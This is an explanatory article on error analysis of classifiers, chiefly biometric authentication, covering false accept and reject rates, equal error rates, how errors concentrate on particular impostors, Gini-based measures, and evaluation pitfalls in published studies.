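# Error analysis of classifiers as a way to find vulnerabilities, and how it differs from aggregate benchmarking

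## What is an error analysis of a classifier?

Error analysis is the study of which cases a classifier gets wrong, what those cases have in common and why they go wrong. A classifier is a learned program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label an email "spam" or "not spam", a face in front of a phone "owner" or "stranger", or a sentence in a medical record "reports a fever" or "does not". Developers usually compare classifiers on an aggregate benchmark, a fixed test set whose results they average into one or a few scores. The average gives the number of errors, while an error analysis also gives their distribution over units. A unit is anything errors may cluster on, such as a user, a pair of attacker and victim, an author, a word or a kind of input. Two classifiers with the same average can have completely different error distributions, and for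 security that difference can matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers compute a score, a number measuring how well the input fits a class, and compare it with a threshold. For example, a phone that unlocks by face compares the camera image with a template, the reference stored during setup, and unlocks if the similarity reaches the threshold. The data don't determine where the threshold must be, and *Evaluating a classifier*, a university course page from EPFL, describes it as a choice. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another.

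A classifier makes a false accept when it lets through a person or item it should have stopped, and a false reject when it stops one it should have let through. For a threshold *t*, the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts that score *t* or higher, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine attempts that score below *t*. Raising *t* never increases the FAR or decreases the FRR.

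Fields use different and sometimes conflicting names for these errors. In the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues (2025) use "false match" for an impostor who gets through and "false non-match" for an owner who does not. Statisticians speak of false positives (Type I errors, false alarms) and false negatives (Type II errors, misses), as a table from Queen's University sets out. Which term applies depends on what counts as positive. An attacker who gets in is a false negative if the system is looking for attackers, but a false positive if it is looking for the owner. Specialists also mix up the terms. Eberz (2018), in *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, gives "false match" as another name for the false reject rate, the reverse of NIST's usage. "Accept" and "reject"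 can also be confusing, because a false match does not always lead to acceptance. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes a person who truthfully claims *not* to be in a database and is rejected because of a false match.

A confusion matrix sets the true class of each case against the class that the classifier assigned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone handles 1,000 attempts to unlock it:

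| | Phone accepts | Phone rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (800 attempts) | 760 | 40 |
| Impostors (200 attempts) | 20 | 180 |

The FRR is 40/800, or 5%, and the FAR is 20/200, or 10%. The accuracy, the share of all attempts that the phone decides correctly, is 94%. The manufacturer then raises the threshold, and the phone rejects 96 of the owner's attempts and accepts 8 of the impostors'. The FRR rises to 12% and the FAR falls to 4%. Accuracy drops to 89.6%, although the phone is now harder for an impostor to unlock.

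Repeating this for every threshold and plotting the share of correct accepts against the FAR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. At one point on the curve, the FAR and the FRR are equal. Their shared value is the equal error rate (EER), which is between 5% and 10% in this example and does not depend on the choice of threshold.

A system doesn't have to run at that point. NIST explains that designers usually favor few false matches, because a rejected owner can often try again or log in another way. NIST's own limits are also stricter on false matches. It requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, but only recommends a false non-match rate below 5%.

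### From a list of errors to a cause

The table above puts all impostors into one row. Eberz describes a larger confusion matrix, with a row for each user's template and a column for each person whose samples the system compares with those templates. The diagonal cells hold the share of genuine samples that the system accepts. Every other cell holds the FAR of one attacker against one victim. A system with 30 users needs 900 cells, which makes the matrix awkward to print and hard to compare across systems. However, a high value off the diagonal identifies a person who regularly passes as another.

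An analyst who has built such a matrix has collected the errors and grouped them by unit. The analyst must still look for repetition, form a hypothesis about the cause and test it on new data, and each of these steps can fail in a different way.

Collecting errors takes care. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) is about programs that extract facts from clinical notes. In it, a formal error analysis means examining by hand the cases where the program's output differed from human annotation. The analysis therefore depends heavily on the annotation. If the annotators could see more than the program, such as earlier notes about the same patient, some of the disagreement reflects information the program never had. The choice of data also matters. Patterson and colleagues reserve a development set for this work and don't open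 the final test set until they have fixed every parameter, because a developer who has studied the test errors will tune the program to them.

Grouping errors gives unreliable results when the groups are vague or the sample is small. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten published error analyses of language-processing models and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the model's errors. They also asked experts to reproduce a group of errors of the same error type from its description in an earlier paper, and the experts' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. They propose writing each group as a query that a computer can run, such as "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long" (a token is roughly a word), and running it over the whole dataset, including the examples the model got right.

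An error analysis that leaves out the correct answers can be badly misleading. Wu and colleagues give an example using BiDAF, a model that answers a question by marking a span of words in a passage. It chooses among spans rather than a short list of classes, but the same analysis applies. Four of the ten experts in their study suspected that BiDAF recognises what type of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a number, but then marks the wrong one. The dataset held 192 errors that fitted this pattern, 5.7% of the total, and someone who read only those would have thought the suspicion confirmed. But BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 80% of the questions whose answer was a named entity (a person, date, number or the like), and to 79% of those where the passage also held another entity of the same type, so the extra entities hardly made the questions harder.

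Wu and colleagues then tested the cause. In each of the 192 passages, they replaced the wrongly marked words with a meaningless symbol and ran the model again. It chose the right answer in 91 cases, a different wrong answer (almost always another competitor) in 56, and the symbol itself in the remaining 45. So competitors do confuse BiDAF when it makes this kind of error, but its errors are not concentrated in passages with competitors. An analyst needs to compare errors with correct cases to learn whether errors concentrate, and to change the input to learn why they occur.

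Looking for repetition means separating systematic errors from random ones. An error is systematic if it recurs for the same unit more often than chance would produce at the average error rate, and random if it falls on units by chance and doesn't predict the next one. If the average FAR is 10% and one impostor passes five checks out of five, chance alone would produce that run once in 100,000 tries. Patterson and colleagues instead call errors systematic when they share a cause, such as a term missing from the program's dictionary, and a single repair removes them all. Their random errors, such as novel misspellings, have no common cause, and adding special rules for each of them makes the results worse elsewhere. The two definitions will usually pick out the same errors, but recurrence is visible in the data before anyone knows the cause, so an analysis has to start with recurrence.

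A pattern found in one batch of errors may be an accident of that batch, so the analyst tests it on new data. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes an automated version of this step for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The software groups an agent's failures by cause and describes each group, and its developers evaluate the descriptions on failures they had withheld. When the aim is to fix the errors, the test also begins another round of analysis. Patterson and colleagues consider whether a systematic error is worth fixing, fix it if so, then test and analyse again until no systematic error remains that they could feasibly fix.

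### Ten impostors and two systems

Eberz works on continuous authentication, in which a system keeps checking that the user is still the person who logged in, based on how they walk, swipe or move their eyes. He points out that a 10% false acceptance rate (FAR) can arise in two very different situations. For example, two such systems, A and B, might each face ten impostors who each sit down at somebody else's unlocked computer.

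In system A, every impostor passes 10% of the checks. If the checks are independent, the chance that a given impostor is still undetected after three of them is 0.1³, or 0.1%, and the chance that any of the ten is still undetected is about 1%. In system B, one impostor always passes and the other nine never do, so the first check catches the nine and further checks never catch the tenth.

Systems A and B have the same average false accept rate (FAR). Researchers typically compute the FAR on recorded data, where every check runs even if the system has already caught the impostor, so three checks on each of ten impostors make thirty. System A accepts three of the thirty on average, and system B accepts exactly three. The analyst discovers that all three of B's false accepts come from one person only by grouping them by impostor.

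The 0.1% holds only if an impostor's attempts are independent. If an impostor who has passed once is more likely to pass again, A becomes more like B, and real systems lie somewhere between the two. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can measure how close a system is to B. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (2017), the conference paper behind this part of Eberz's thesis, reports that systematic errors are very common across 16 biometric datasets.

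A becomes the less secure system when an attacker needs to pass only once. Suppose A and B guard a login and allow five tries in a row, NIST's basic limit before a forced delay. In A, each impostor gets in with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41%, so on average four of the ten succeed. In B, only one does, though he can get in again the next day. Concentrated false accepts are so dangerous in continuous authentication because an intruder has to pass every check, and hardly anyone can do that without a systematic error.

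It is often better for false rejects to be concentrated on a few users than spread evenly. A system that checks each user once a minute makes 480 checks per user in an eight-hour day. With an FRR of 1% and evenly spread false rejects, it would interrupt every user nearly five times a day. In a company of 100 people, the same 1% could come from a single employee whom the system always rejects. The other 99 could then work undisturbed, and the operator could give that employee another way in, such as a different biometric. Eberz adds that the operator can also investigate why the system fails for that employee; with eye tracking, the reason may be poor calibration.

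NIST requires providers to offer a non-biometric alternative in any case. The alternative must be as hard to get past as the check it replaces, or attackers will use it instead. The few legitimate users who are rejected are still inconvenienced, but they can be helped, and the operator hears about them because people who cannot log in complain. The operator may never learn about an impostor whom the system accepts as the owner, since he has no reason to complain.

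System B also illustrates the difference between an error, a systematic error, a flaw and an exploitable flaw. An error is one impostor passing one check, and it is systematic if the same impostor passes repeatedly. The flaw is whatever in the classifier or its training data makes the error recur, such as a heavy reliance on pupil size when two users have similar pupils. The flaw is exploitable if someone can predict the error, cause it at will and gain from it, which depends on that person's goals, knowledge and abilities. The tenth impostor can exploit the flaw only once he has found out whose computer will accept him as its owner.

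## What does an average score tell, and what does it hide?

A benchmark that reports only the false accept rate (FAR) gives the two systems with ten impostors the same score, 10%. A bank budgeting for next year's fraud can use this average to estimate how many errors to expect. But if the bank is worried about one clerk working undetected at a colleague's computer, it needs to see the errors grouped by person.

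### What an average is good for

Suppose a system handles *N* login attempts, a share *q* of them from impostors, and that each false accept costs *a* and each false reject costs *b*. The expected loss is

*N* × [*q* × FAR × *a* + (1 − *q*) × FRR × *b*]

The formula can leave out how the errors are spread over people, because expected values add up whether or not the errors cluster. For example, when the phone's manufacturer raised the threshold, false accepts per 1,000 attempts fell from 20 to 8 and false rejects rose from 40 to 96. The change is worthwhile if a false accept is more than 56/12, or about 4.7, times as bad as a false reject.

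Averages also need little data. About 1,000 independent trials are enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within two percentage points. Getting the same precision for every pair of attacker and victim among 30 users would take 1,000 trials for each of 870 pairs. A single number per system also lets researchers rank systems and track progress from year to year.

The loss formula assumes that future cases resemble the test cases and that every error of one kind does the same harm. The first assumption fails when an attacker picks his victim, and the second fails when an intruder stays at a computer all day, since his hundredth false accept may do far more harm than somebody else's first. Eberz therefore accepts the equal error rate (EER) as a sensible metric for one-time logins but objects to it for continuous authentication, where errors accumulate for as long as the system runs.

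Error analysis serves a different purpose and needs different data:

| | Aggregate benchmarking | Error analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rank systems, track progress, estimate expected loss | Find out which cases a system keeps getting wrong, and why |
| Sampling | Cases that resemble expected use | Repeated trials on each unit, often with extra cases where errors seem likely |
| Unit | The single trial | A user, an attacker-victim pair, an author, a kind of input |
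| Output | One or a few scores, ideally with error bars | A distribution of errors over units, and a tested explanation |
| Typical mistake | Taking a good average as proof that every unit is safe | Taking an accident in a small batch of errors for a pattern |

Because the two kinds of test sample cases differently, neither can replace the other. An analyst cannot estimate the overall error rate from a collection of deliberately chosen difficult cases. A benchmark with one trial per user may estimate that rate very well, but an analyst cannot use it to find errors that recur for the same user.

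### Why pooled results cannot reveal concentration

A short calculation shows why. Suppose each unit has its own error probability *p*, and *p* varies across units with mean *m*. A tester picks a unit at random, runs one trial and writes down 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The variance of that outcome has two parts:

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*) = *m*(1 − *m*)

The first part is the average chance variation within a unit, and the second is the variation between units. E[*p*(1 − *p*)] equals *m* − E[*p*²] and Var(*p*) equals E[*p*²] − *m*², so the E[*p*²] terms cancel and the sum depends only on the mean.

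In system A, where every impostor passes 10% of the checks, the total variance of 0.09 is all within impostors. In system B, where one impostor in ten always passes and the rest never do, the total is the same but is all between impostors. A million trials, each on a new impostor, would estimate the 10% very precisely but still not distinguish A from B, because the mean of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 fully determines its distribution.

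Repeated trials on the same unit do separate the systems. The probability that an impostor passes two checks out of two is E[*p*²], which is 1% in A and 10% in B. The correlation between two trials on the same unit is

*r* = Var(*p*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

and runs from 0 in A to 1 in B. To estimate it, a tester has to record which unit each trial came from, and a paper that prints only totals withholds that record from its readers. Most papers do print only totals. Of the 25 continuous authentication systems that Eberz reviewed, only two came with a confusion matrix broken down by user, and most of the papers gave no more than the mean of each error rate over all users.

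### What concentration does to error bars

The same correlation makes the average itself less certain than it looks. If a tester runs *k* trials on each unit, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 100 users, 50 trials each and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 5,000 trials carry about as much information as 463 independent ones. For an error rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is ±2.7 percentage points, but ignoring the clustering would shrink it to ±0.8. A difference of 1.5 points between two systems would then look clear, even though the systems might well be equal.

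Extra trials on the same people add little information about the average. With 500 trials per user instead of 50, the test would have 50,000 trials, worth 496 independent ones. Recruiting more people helps much more: 5,000 trials spread over 500 users, ten each, are worth about 1,786. In the extreme case of system B, where *r* is 1, an impostor's trials after the first add nothing to the estimate of the average, but only those later trials can show that he always passes.

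*FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) studied touch authentication, in which a phone recognises its user by how they swipe. Its remote participants supplied about 2,500 swipes each on average, yet the mean equal error rate (EER) was much less certain when it came from fewer people. For the 19 participants who used one iPhone model, the mean EER was 14.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±6.3 points. For the 73 who used another model, it was 11.8%, with an interval of ±1.6 points.

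Low error rates make the problem worse. If a test of *n* independent trials produces no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of 3. Showing a false match rate below 1 in 10,000 this way takes 30,000 comparisons without an error. A tester could get them from only 246 volunteers, who form 30,135 pairs. But each volunteer appears in 245 of those pairs, so the comparisons are not independent, and one person with unusually common features could affect hundreds of them. A bootstrap can account for this. The tester draws people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, recalculates the error rate, and does this many times to see how much the rate varies. The 2017 drafts of FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules by which an industry association certifies biometric products, already had sections on the rule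 of 3 and bootstrapping.

The design effect formula assumes that trials cluster on only one kind of unit. But each impostor trial involves both an attacker and a victim, and errors can recur across trials that share either one, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives.

### Similar equal error rates, different systems

The equal error rate (EER) hides differences between people by averaging over them, and it leaves out performance at all thresholds but one. *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows the consequences with two existing systems. Touchalytics, which recognises people by how they touch a phone screen, has an EER of 0.198. A system built on SVC2004, a collection of handwritten signatures, has an EER of 0.185. A developer who compared only EERs would switch from touch to signatures. But if the application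 requires a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1, touch accepts 0.8 of the true users and signatures only 0.6, so the switch would double the number of true users rejected.

Every ROC curve starts where the system accepts nobody and ends where it accepts everybody. The EER fixes only one point in between, so many different curves can share the same EER. Sugrim and colleagues constructed a family of curves by sliding the range in which owners' and impostors' scores overlap, while keeping its width constant. The curves have nearly the same EER, and the area under them (the probability that a random owner outscores a random impostor) varies only between 0.84 and 0.88. Yet at one end of the family, the system can accept a good share of owners without accepting any impostors. At the other end, it cannot accept any owners without risking accepting an impostor, but it is the better choice for applications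 that tolerate a FAR above the EER.

So the ranking of systems depends on the FAR that an application can tolerate. Sugrim and colleagues added a third system, which recognises people by how they type a password. It did not have the lowest EER, but it was clearly the best of the three at a FAR of 0.1 and the worst at 0.3 or above.

Accuracy can also mislead because it depends on the mix of owners and impostors in the test. Sugrim and colleagues simulated 2,000 measurements, half of them from owners, and a poor scoring function that reached an accuracy of about 60% at best. When they changed the mix to 10% owners and 90% impostors, the same function's best accuracy rose to about 90%. A system that rejects everyone would also be 90% accurate on that mix.

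Researchers can easily create such lopsided tests by recording the same amount of data from each participant, then treating one as the owner and all others as impostors. With 40 participants, a system that rejects everyone is right 97.5% of the time. That would be the fifth-best accuracy among the papers in Sugrim and colleagues' survey, where the top five range from 97% to 99.3%. Those papers may not have used lopsided tests, but readers can't tell from the accuracy alone.

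The survey covered 35 papers from 2016 to 2018, all of which proposed an authentication system based on machine learning and appeared at leading venues. Sugrim and colleagues found no common way of reporting results:

- Sixteen papers included an ROC curve.
- Twenty-three had a lopsided mix of owners and impostors.
- Seventeen left out settings of the learning algorithm that another researcher would need to rebuild the system.
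- Seven drew direct conclusions from comparing summary numbers such as the EER, and 22 reported such a number in the expectation that readers would compare it.

In the slides for their talk, Sugrim and colleagues count 38 systems and find some flaw in the reporting of 36.

Sugrim and colleagues recommend publishing the ROC curve together with a histogram of the raw scores, drawn separately for owners and impostors and without rescaling either group. The histogram makes it obvious when a test has many more samples from one group than the other, and it shows how sensitive the system is to a small change in the threshold. Both graphs help a developer choose a threshold, but they do not show whether errors are concentrated among a few impostors, because they pool all impostors. Sugrim and colleagues also reject a "Gini coefficient", but it is not the measure of inequality that Eberz uses.

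### Test designs that flatter the average

The average error itself is often too low, because researchers usually record data first and simulate the authentication system afterwards, and the simulation can include information that a real system would not have.

One common source is the choice of training data. A real system learns a user's behaviour during setup and then has to recognise that user the following week. In a simulation, all the recordings exist from the start, so a researcher can pick training samples at random from the whole period. The classifier then learns from Thursday's behaviour before it classifies Wednesday's, and most test samples have a close neighbour in the training data. Eberz notes that researchers had already documented the same problem in malware detection, where a random split lets a detector learn from malware that did not exist when the test file appeared.

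The other source is the choice of people in the training data. Many systems learn to separate the owner from a group of other people. Researchers often use all the remaining participants as that group and then use them again as attackers, so the classifier has already seen samples of every attacker, labelled as somebody to reject. This can be realistic for a company that has recordings of all its employees and wants to detect when they use each other's computers, but it is unrealistic for a stolen phone. It can also hinder error analysis, because training on an impostor may remove the repeated false accepts that an analyst is looking for.

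*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* found at least one of these two practices in 13 of 25 papers, and another six didn't describe their method. Selecting training data randomly lowered the measured error rates by up to 81%, and including attacker data lowered them by up to 63%. These are relative reductions, so a true EER of 10% could appear as 1.9% in the first case and 3.7% in the second. Random selection mattered most for datasets recorded over longer periods, such as eye movements over two weeks. It hardly mattered for mouse movements recorded in a short time, because the users' behaviour had little time to change.

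Georgiev and colleagues, from the same research group at Oxford, later repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They reviewed 30 studies of touch authentication and found at least one of six pitfalls in each. They then collected about 1.2 million swipes from 515 people, of whom 470 took part remotely on their own iPhones for up to 31 days and 45 used three Android phones in a laboratory.

The mean equal error rate (EER) was 6.4% when the training data was drawn at random from all sessions, but about 10.2% when the training and test sessions were kept apart, as they have to be in a real system. Including attacker data in training lowered the EER by 2.55 percentage points in tests with 40 users, the median number in the reviewed studies. This reduction shrank from 6.9 points in the smallest tests to 0.3 in the largest, because each attacker made up a smaller part of the training data as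 the number of users grew. Four out of five of the reviewed studies included attacker data.

Studies that let participants use their own phones often pool all the models, so the classifier can partly recognise the phone instead of the person. Georgiev and colleagues trained a separate classifier to guess the phone model from a single swipe, and it was right 44% of the time, against 11% for random guessing among nine models. An attacker who has picked up the victim's phone is using the same model, so the classifier can't use this clue in a real attack. For iPhone 7 users, the EER was 11.8% when everyone in the test had that model and 8.7% in an equally large group with mixed models. The EER was higher in the single-model group for all nine models, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them.

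Together, the pitfalls of mixing phones, choosing training data at random and including attackers in the training set lowered the EER for 40 users from 13.8% under realistic conditions to 4.9%. The gap was between 8.9 and 10.4 percentage points for all four types of classifier tested, so it is not specific to one algorithm. Calculated as in *Evaluating behavioral biometrics*, the combined reduction is 64%, and random training data alone accounts for 37%, well below the earlier maximum of 81%, which came from the worst-affected dataset. The effect has the same direction in both studies, and in either it is large enough to reverse the ranking of two systems whose developers tested them differently.

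Published averages are also hard to compare because some systems combine several samples into one decision. This isn't a mistake, but Eberz notes that it can cut the error rate tenfold, and six of the 25 papers he reviewed did not state whether they did it. In the touch data, the EER fell from 8.2% for single swipes to 5.9% for pairs and below 3% for groups of twelve. Combining samples also delays the decision. Twenty swipes take about 14 seconds, during which an intruder can use the phone. The method mainly reduces random errors, so it would not stop the tenth impostor in system B.

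The other choice is the threshold. A researcher who calculates an EER sets the threshold on the test data, but a deployed system needs one before it sees those data. Georgiev and colleagues found an error rate of 8.7% with a threshold chosen on the test data and 10.2% with one chosen on the training data.

Readers can rarely correct for this. Only eight of the 30 touch studies had published their data, and the links to two of those datasets no longer worked. None of the studies had published its complete code.

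### What rules and standards ask for

Regulators and standards bodies increasingly want more than an overall average, and they mostly ask for a separate figure for each demographic group. NIST (2025) finished the fourth revision of its digital identity guidelines in July 2025. During the drafting, Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that NIST was tightening the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The final limit applies to each demographic group separately, so a provider cannot offset a high rate in one group with a low rate in another.

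Industry certification is less strict on this point. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) include an optional evaluation of differences between demographic groups. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers how to measure such differences in biometric systems.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document both overall accuracy and accuracy for the specific people or groups the system is meant to be used on. This requirement does not apply yet. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so it does not cover ordinary phone unlocking.

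Error rates for each group would show that a face recognition system works badly for older women, for example, while an overall average might not. But a group's error rate is still an average over its members. A group of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, so a system could meet a false match rate limit of 1 in 10,000 even if about 50 of those pairs matched every time. Up to 100 people in the group would then each have a double who could unlock their phone at any time.

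## How is the concentration of errors measured?

To see which members of a group keep causing errors, an analyst needs an error rate for each unit, such as the false accept rate (FAR) for each of the 870 attacker-victim pairs among 30 users. Eberz compared several ways of reducing these rates to one or two numbers. Each has a weakness, and chance can distort all of them when a test has few trials per unit.

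### Worst cases and undetected attackers

The simplest measure is the highest error rate of any unit. It grows with the size of the test, because a larger group of people is more likely to include two who are very similar. Chance also raises it. Suppose 200 users all have a true false reject rate (FRR) of 4% and each makes 50 attempts. In about half of such tests, at least one user is rejected seven or more times, an apparent FRR of at least 14%. The maximum also ranks systems poorly, since many of them share the worst possible value. The highest FAR was 100% in nine of Eberz's 16 datasets.

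An analyst can instead report the share of attacker-victim pairs that the system always accepts. The result depends heavily on the number of trials. A pair with a true FAR of 90% has a 35% chance of passing ten checks out of ten, but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 out of 50, so in a short test many such pairs appear to be always accepted. A small share of pairs can also involve a large share of users. In a test with 30 users, 2% of the 870 pairs is about 17 pairs, which could involve 17 different attackers, more than half of the users.

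The systematic false negative rate is the share of attackers whom the system never detects within the available data. Eberz calculates it at a setting where the system never rejects a genuine user in the data. At that setting, an eye-tracking system with an equal error rate (EER) of only 1.0% failed to detect 15.4% of attackers. However, if all users share one threshold, the worst genuine sample determines it, so one badly calibrated user can make the whole system look insecure.

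Because the systematic false negative rate is defined "within the available data", it depends on the length of the recordings. As with the share of pairs, a short recording makes attackers whom the system would soon catch look permanently undetectable, so two systematic false negative rates are comparable only if the recordings have similar lengths.

Eberz adds the median time to detection, the time by which the system has detected half of the attackers. It is measured in seconds, so it reflects how often a system checks its user, which the FAR does not. It becomes infinite once more than half of the attackers go undetected, as happened in several of his eye-tracking tests. When fewer than half go undetected, the median does not show how many do, although these attackers matter most. In another of those tests, the median was 37.5 seconds, although the system never detected a quarter of the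 attackers. A curve of the share of attackers still undetected after each minute would show both the median and the share never detected, and it would make recordings of different lengths easier to compare.

### Standard deviation and kurtosis

The standard deviation of the error rates measures how far they typically lie from their mean. It cannot distinguish a few extreme units from many moderately bad ones, so Eberz considered combining it with the kurtosis, which is larger when a distribution has more extreme outliers. For error rates *p* with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the kurtosis is

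E[(*p* − *m*)⁴] / *σ*⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Eberz would ideally like the FAR to have both a low standard deviation and a low kurtosis, but he rejects using the two together because one system may have the lower standard deviation and another the lower kurtosis, and any rule for choosing between them would be arbitrary.

A more serious problem with kurtosis is that it can be low for a very insecure system, because impostors who always pass stop counting as outliers once they are common enough. If a share *m* of impostors always passes and the rest never do, the kurtosis is 1/[*m*(1 − *m*)] − 3. That is 8.1 when one impostor in ten always passes, 1.2 when four in ten do, and 1, the lowest possible value for any distribution, when half do.

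### The Gini coefficient

Eberz settles on the Gini coefficient, the economists' measure of income inequality. The calculation starts by sorting the units from the lowest error rate to the highest. For example, suppose five impostors each attempt the same number of checks:

| FAR of the impostor | Share of impostors so far | Share of false accepts so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0% | 40% | 0% |
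| 5% | 60% | 10% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one gives the Lorenz curve. If all five impostors had the same FAR, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the rates, the further it sags below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is one minus twice the area under the curve. Here the area consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide, with average heights of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.6. The strips' areas add up to 0.16, so the coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68.

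The same number comes from comparing all the units with each other:

*G* = Σ|*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*| / (2*n*²*m*)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of the *n* units. In the example it is 3.4, so the coefficient is again 3.4/(2 × 25 × 0.1) = 0.68. For the two systems with ten impostors and an average FAR of 10%, the coefficient is 0 for system A, where all impostors pass equally often, and 0.9 for system B, where one impostor always passes.

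Halving every error rate leaves the coefficient unchanged. Eberz considers this an advantage because it allows comparisons between systems with different average error rates. But the coefficient therefore doesn't measure how many errors there are, so he wants researchers to publish it with the average.

In machine learning, "Gini coefficient" often means a different quantity, 2 × AUROC − 1, where AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. Sugrim and colleagues use this formula when they criticise the recommendation in *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, the paper behind Eberz's chapter. It measures how well scores separate owners from impostors, so a high value is good, whereas a high value of Eberz's coefficient for false accepts is a warning. Neither can be calculated from the other. Systems A and B could have the same pooled scores, and hence the same AUROC, but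 error coefficients of 0 and 0.9. The objection that the AUROC doesn't show the shape of the curve therefore doesn't apply to Eberz's proposal, which has two other problems.

### A ceiling that falls as errors increase

An income has no upper limit, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. For a given mean *m*, the most unequal arrangement is one in which a share *m* of the units always fails and the rest never do. The Lorenz curve then runs along the bottom until it reaches 1 − *m* and climbs in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it has an area of *m*/2, so the Gini coefficient is

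1 − 2 × *m*/2 = 1 − *m*

The coefficient of a system with a mean error rate of *m* can be at most 1 − *m*. If one impostor in ten always passes and the rest never do, the coefficient is 0.9. If four in ten always pass and the others never do, it is 0.6. The second system has four times as many undetectable impostors, but someone who looked only for a low coefficient would choose it.

This reversal also occurs in real data. Among Eberz's 16 datasets, a gait dataset had the lowest coefficient for false accepts, 0.59, but the largest share of attacker-victim pairs that the system always accepted, 12%. A touchscreen dataset had a coefficient of 0.75, although no pair in it had a FAR above 40%. The EER was 28.4% for the gait system and 3.0% for the touchscreen system. If these are close to the mean FARs, the maximum coefficients are about 0.72 and 0.97, so the gait system reached 82% of its maximum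 and the touchscreen system 77%.

In health economics, Wagstaff (2005), in *The bounds of the concentration index*, studied a relative of the Gini coefficient that ranks people by a variable other than the outcome. For example, it can rank people by wealth to measure whether vaccination is concentrated among the rich or the poor. For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the index also cannot exceed 1 − *m*, where *m* is the share of people vaccinated, so its possible range shrinks as vaccination becomes more common.

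Dividing the coefficient by its maximum removes the effect. In *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025) defend this step by arguing that all maximally unequal distributions should count as equally unequal, whatever their means. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which two judges who take a bribe in every case are equally corrupt even if one hears fewer cases. The adjusted coefficient is also the same for errors and for correct decisions. In system B, the raw coefficient is 0.9 for false accepts but 0.1 for correct rejections, while the adjusted coefficient is 1 for both.

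For security, the principle only makes sense if the average is reported with the coefficient. If one in ten impostors always goes undetected in one system and four in ten always do in another, both systems have an adjusted coefficient of 1, but the second is less secure.

Permanyer and colleagues adjust the standard deviation in the same way, by dividing it by √[*m*(1 − *m*)]. Squaring the result gives the correlation *r* between two trials on the same unit, so an analyst who has estimated *r* to get the error bars right already has a measure of concentration whose maximum does not depend on *m*.

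### How few trials inflate the coefficient

The other problem is that researchers can observe only counts of errors, which vary by chance, and not true error rates. Suppose every user has a true error rate of exactly 5% and makes ten attempts. About 60% of users will have no errors, 32% will have one, and 9% will have two or more. The Gini coefficient of the true rates is 0, but the expected coefficient of the observed rates is about 0.66. A researcher who did not know the true rates might easily conclude that a small minority of users was especially prone to errors.

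The effect fades slowly with more data. If all units share the error rate *m* and each has *n* independent trials, the coefficient produced by chance alone is approximately

√[(1 − *m*) / (π*nm*)]

once each unit can expect two or more errors. At an error rate of 5%, it is still 0.24 with 100 trials per user and 0.08 with 1,000. It also depends on the error rate, so a more accurate system will seem to have more concentrated errors simply because it makes fewer of them.

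Eberz writes that the Gini coefficient does not depend on the number of samples in a dataset, by which he means the number of people. Copying every person in a dataset does leave the coefficient unchanged, although small groups score somewhat low because the coefficient for five units can't exceed 0.8. But the coefficient also depends on the number of trials per person, which varies at least as much between studies. At an error rate of 3%, chance alone would produce the touch dataset's 0.75 with about 11 independent trials per pair. *SoK* (2025), a review of systems that recognise people by how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, goes further than Eberz and takes a high coefficient as a sign that errors are not randomly distributed. This only follows if the coefficient is well above the value chance alone would produce.

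Criminologists have debated the same problem. Their "law of crime concentration" holds that about half of a city's crime occurs on roughly 4% of its streets. But if a city has 28,000 streets and 250 shootings a year, at least 99% of the streets will have none, even if the shootings are distributed at random. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar warn in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* that apparent concentration can be a mechanical result of how much crime a city has.

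In *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues measured the distortion on simulated crimes in 1,000 map cells. They chose the true rates so that the worst 5% of cells accounted for about 22% of crime. When there were few crimes, the usual method put this share close to 100%, and it needed several thousand crimes to get near the true share. Their method assumes that the true rates follow a smooth distribution, fits it to the counts and calculates the concentration from the fitted curve. It came close to the true share with a few hundred crimes. For homicides in Chicago, it gave a yearly concentration less than half of what the usual method gave.

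### The same coefficient applied to groups

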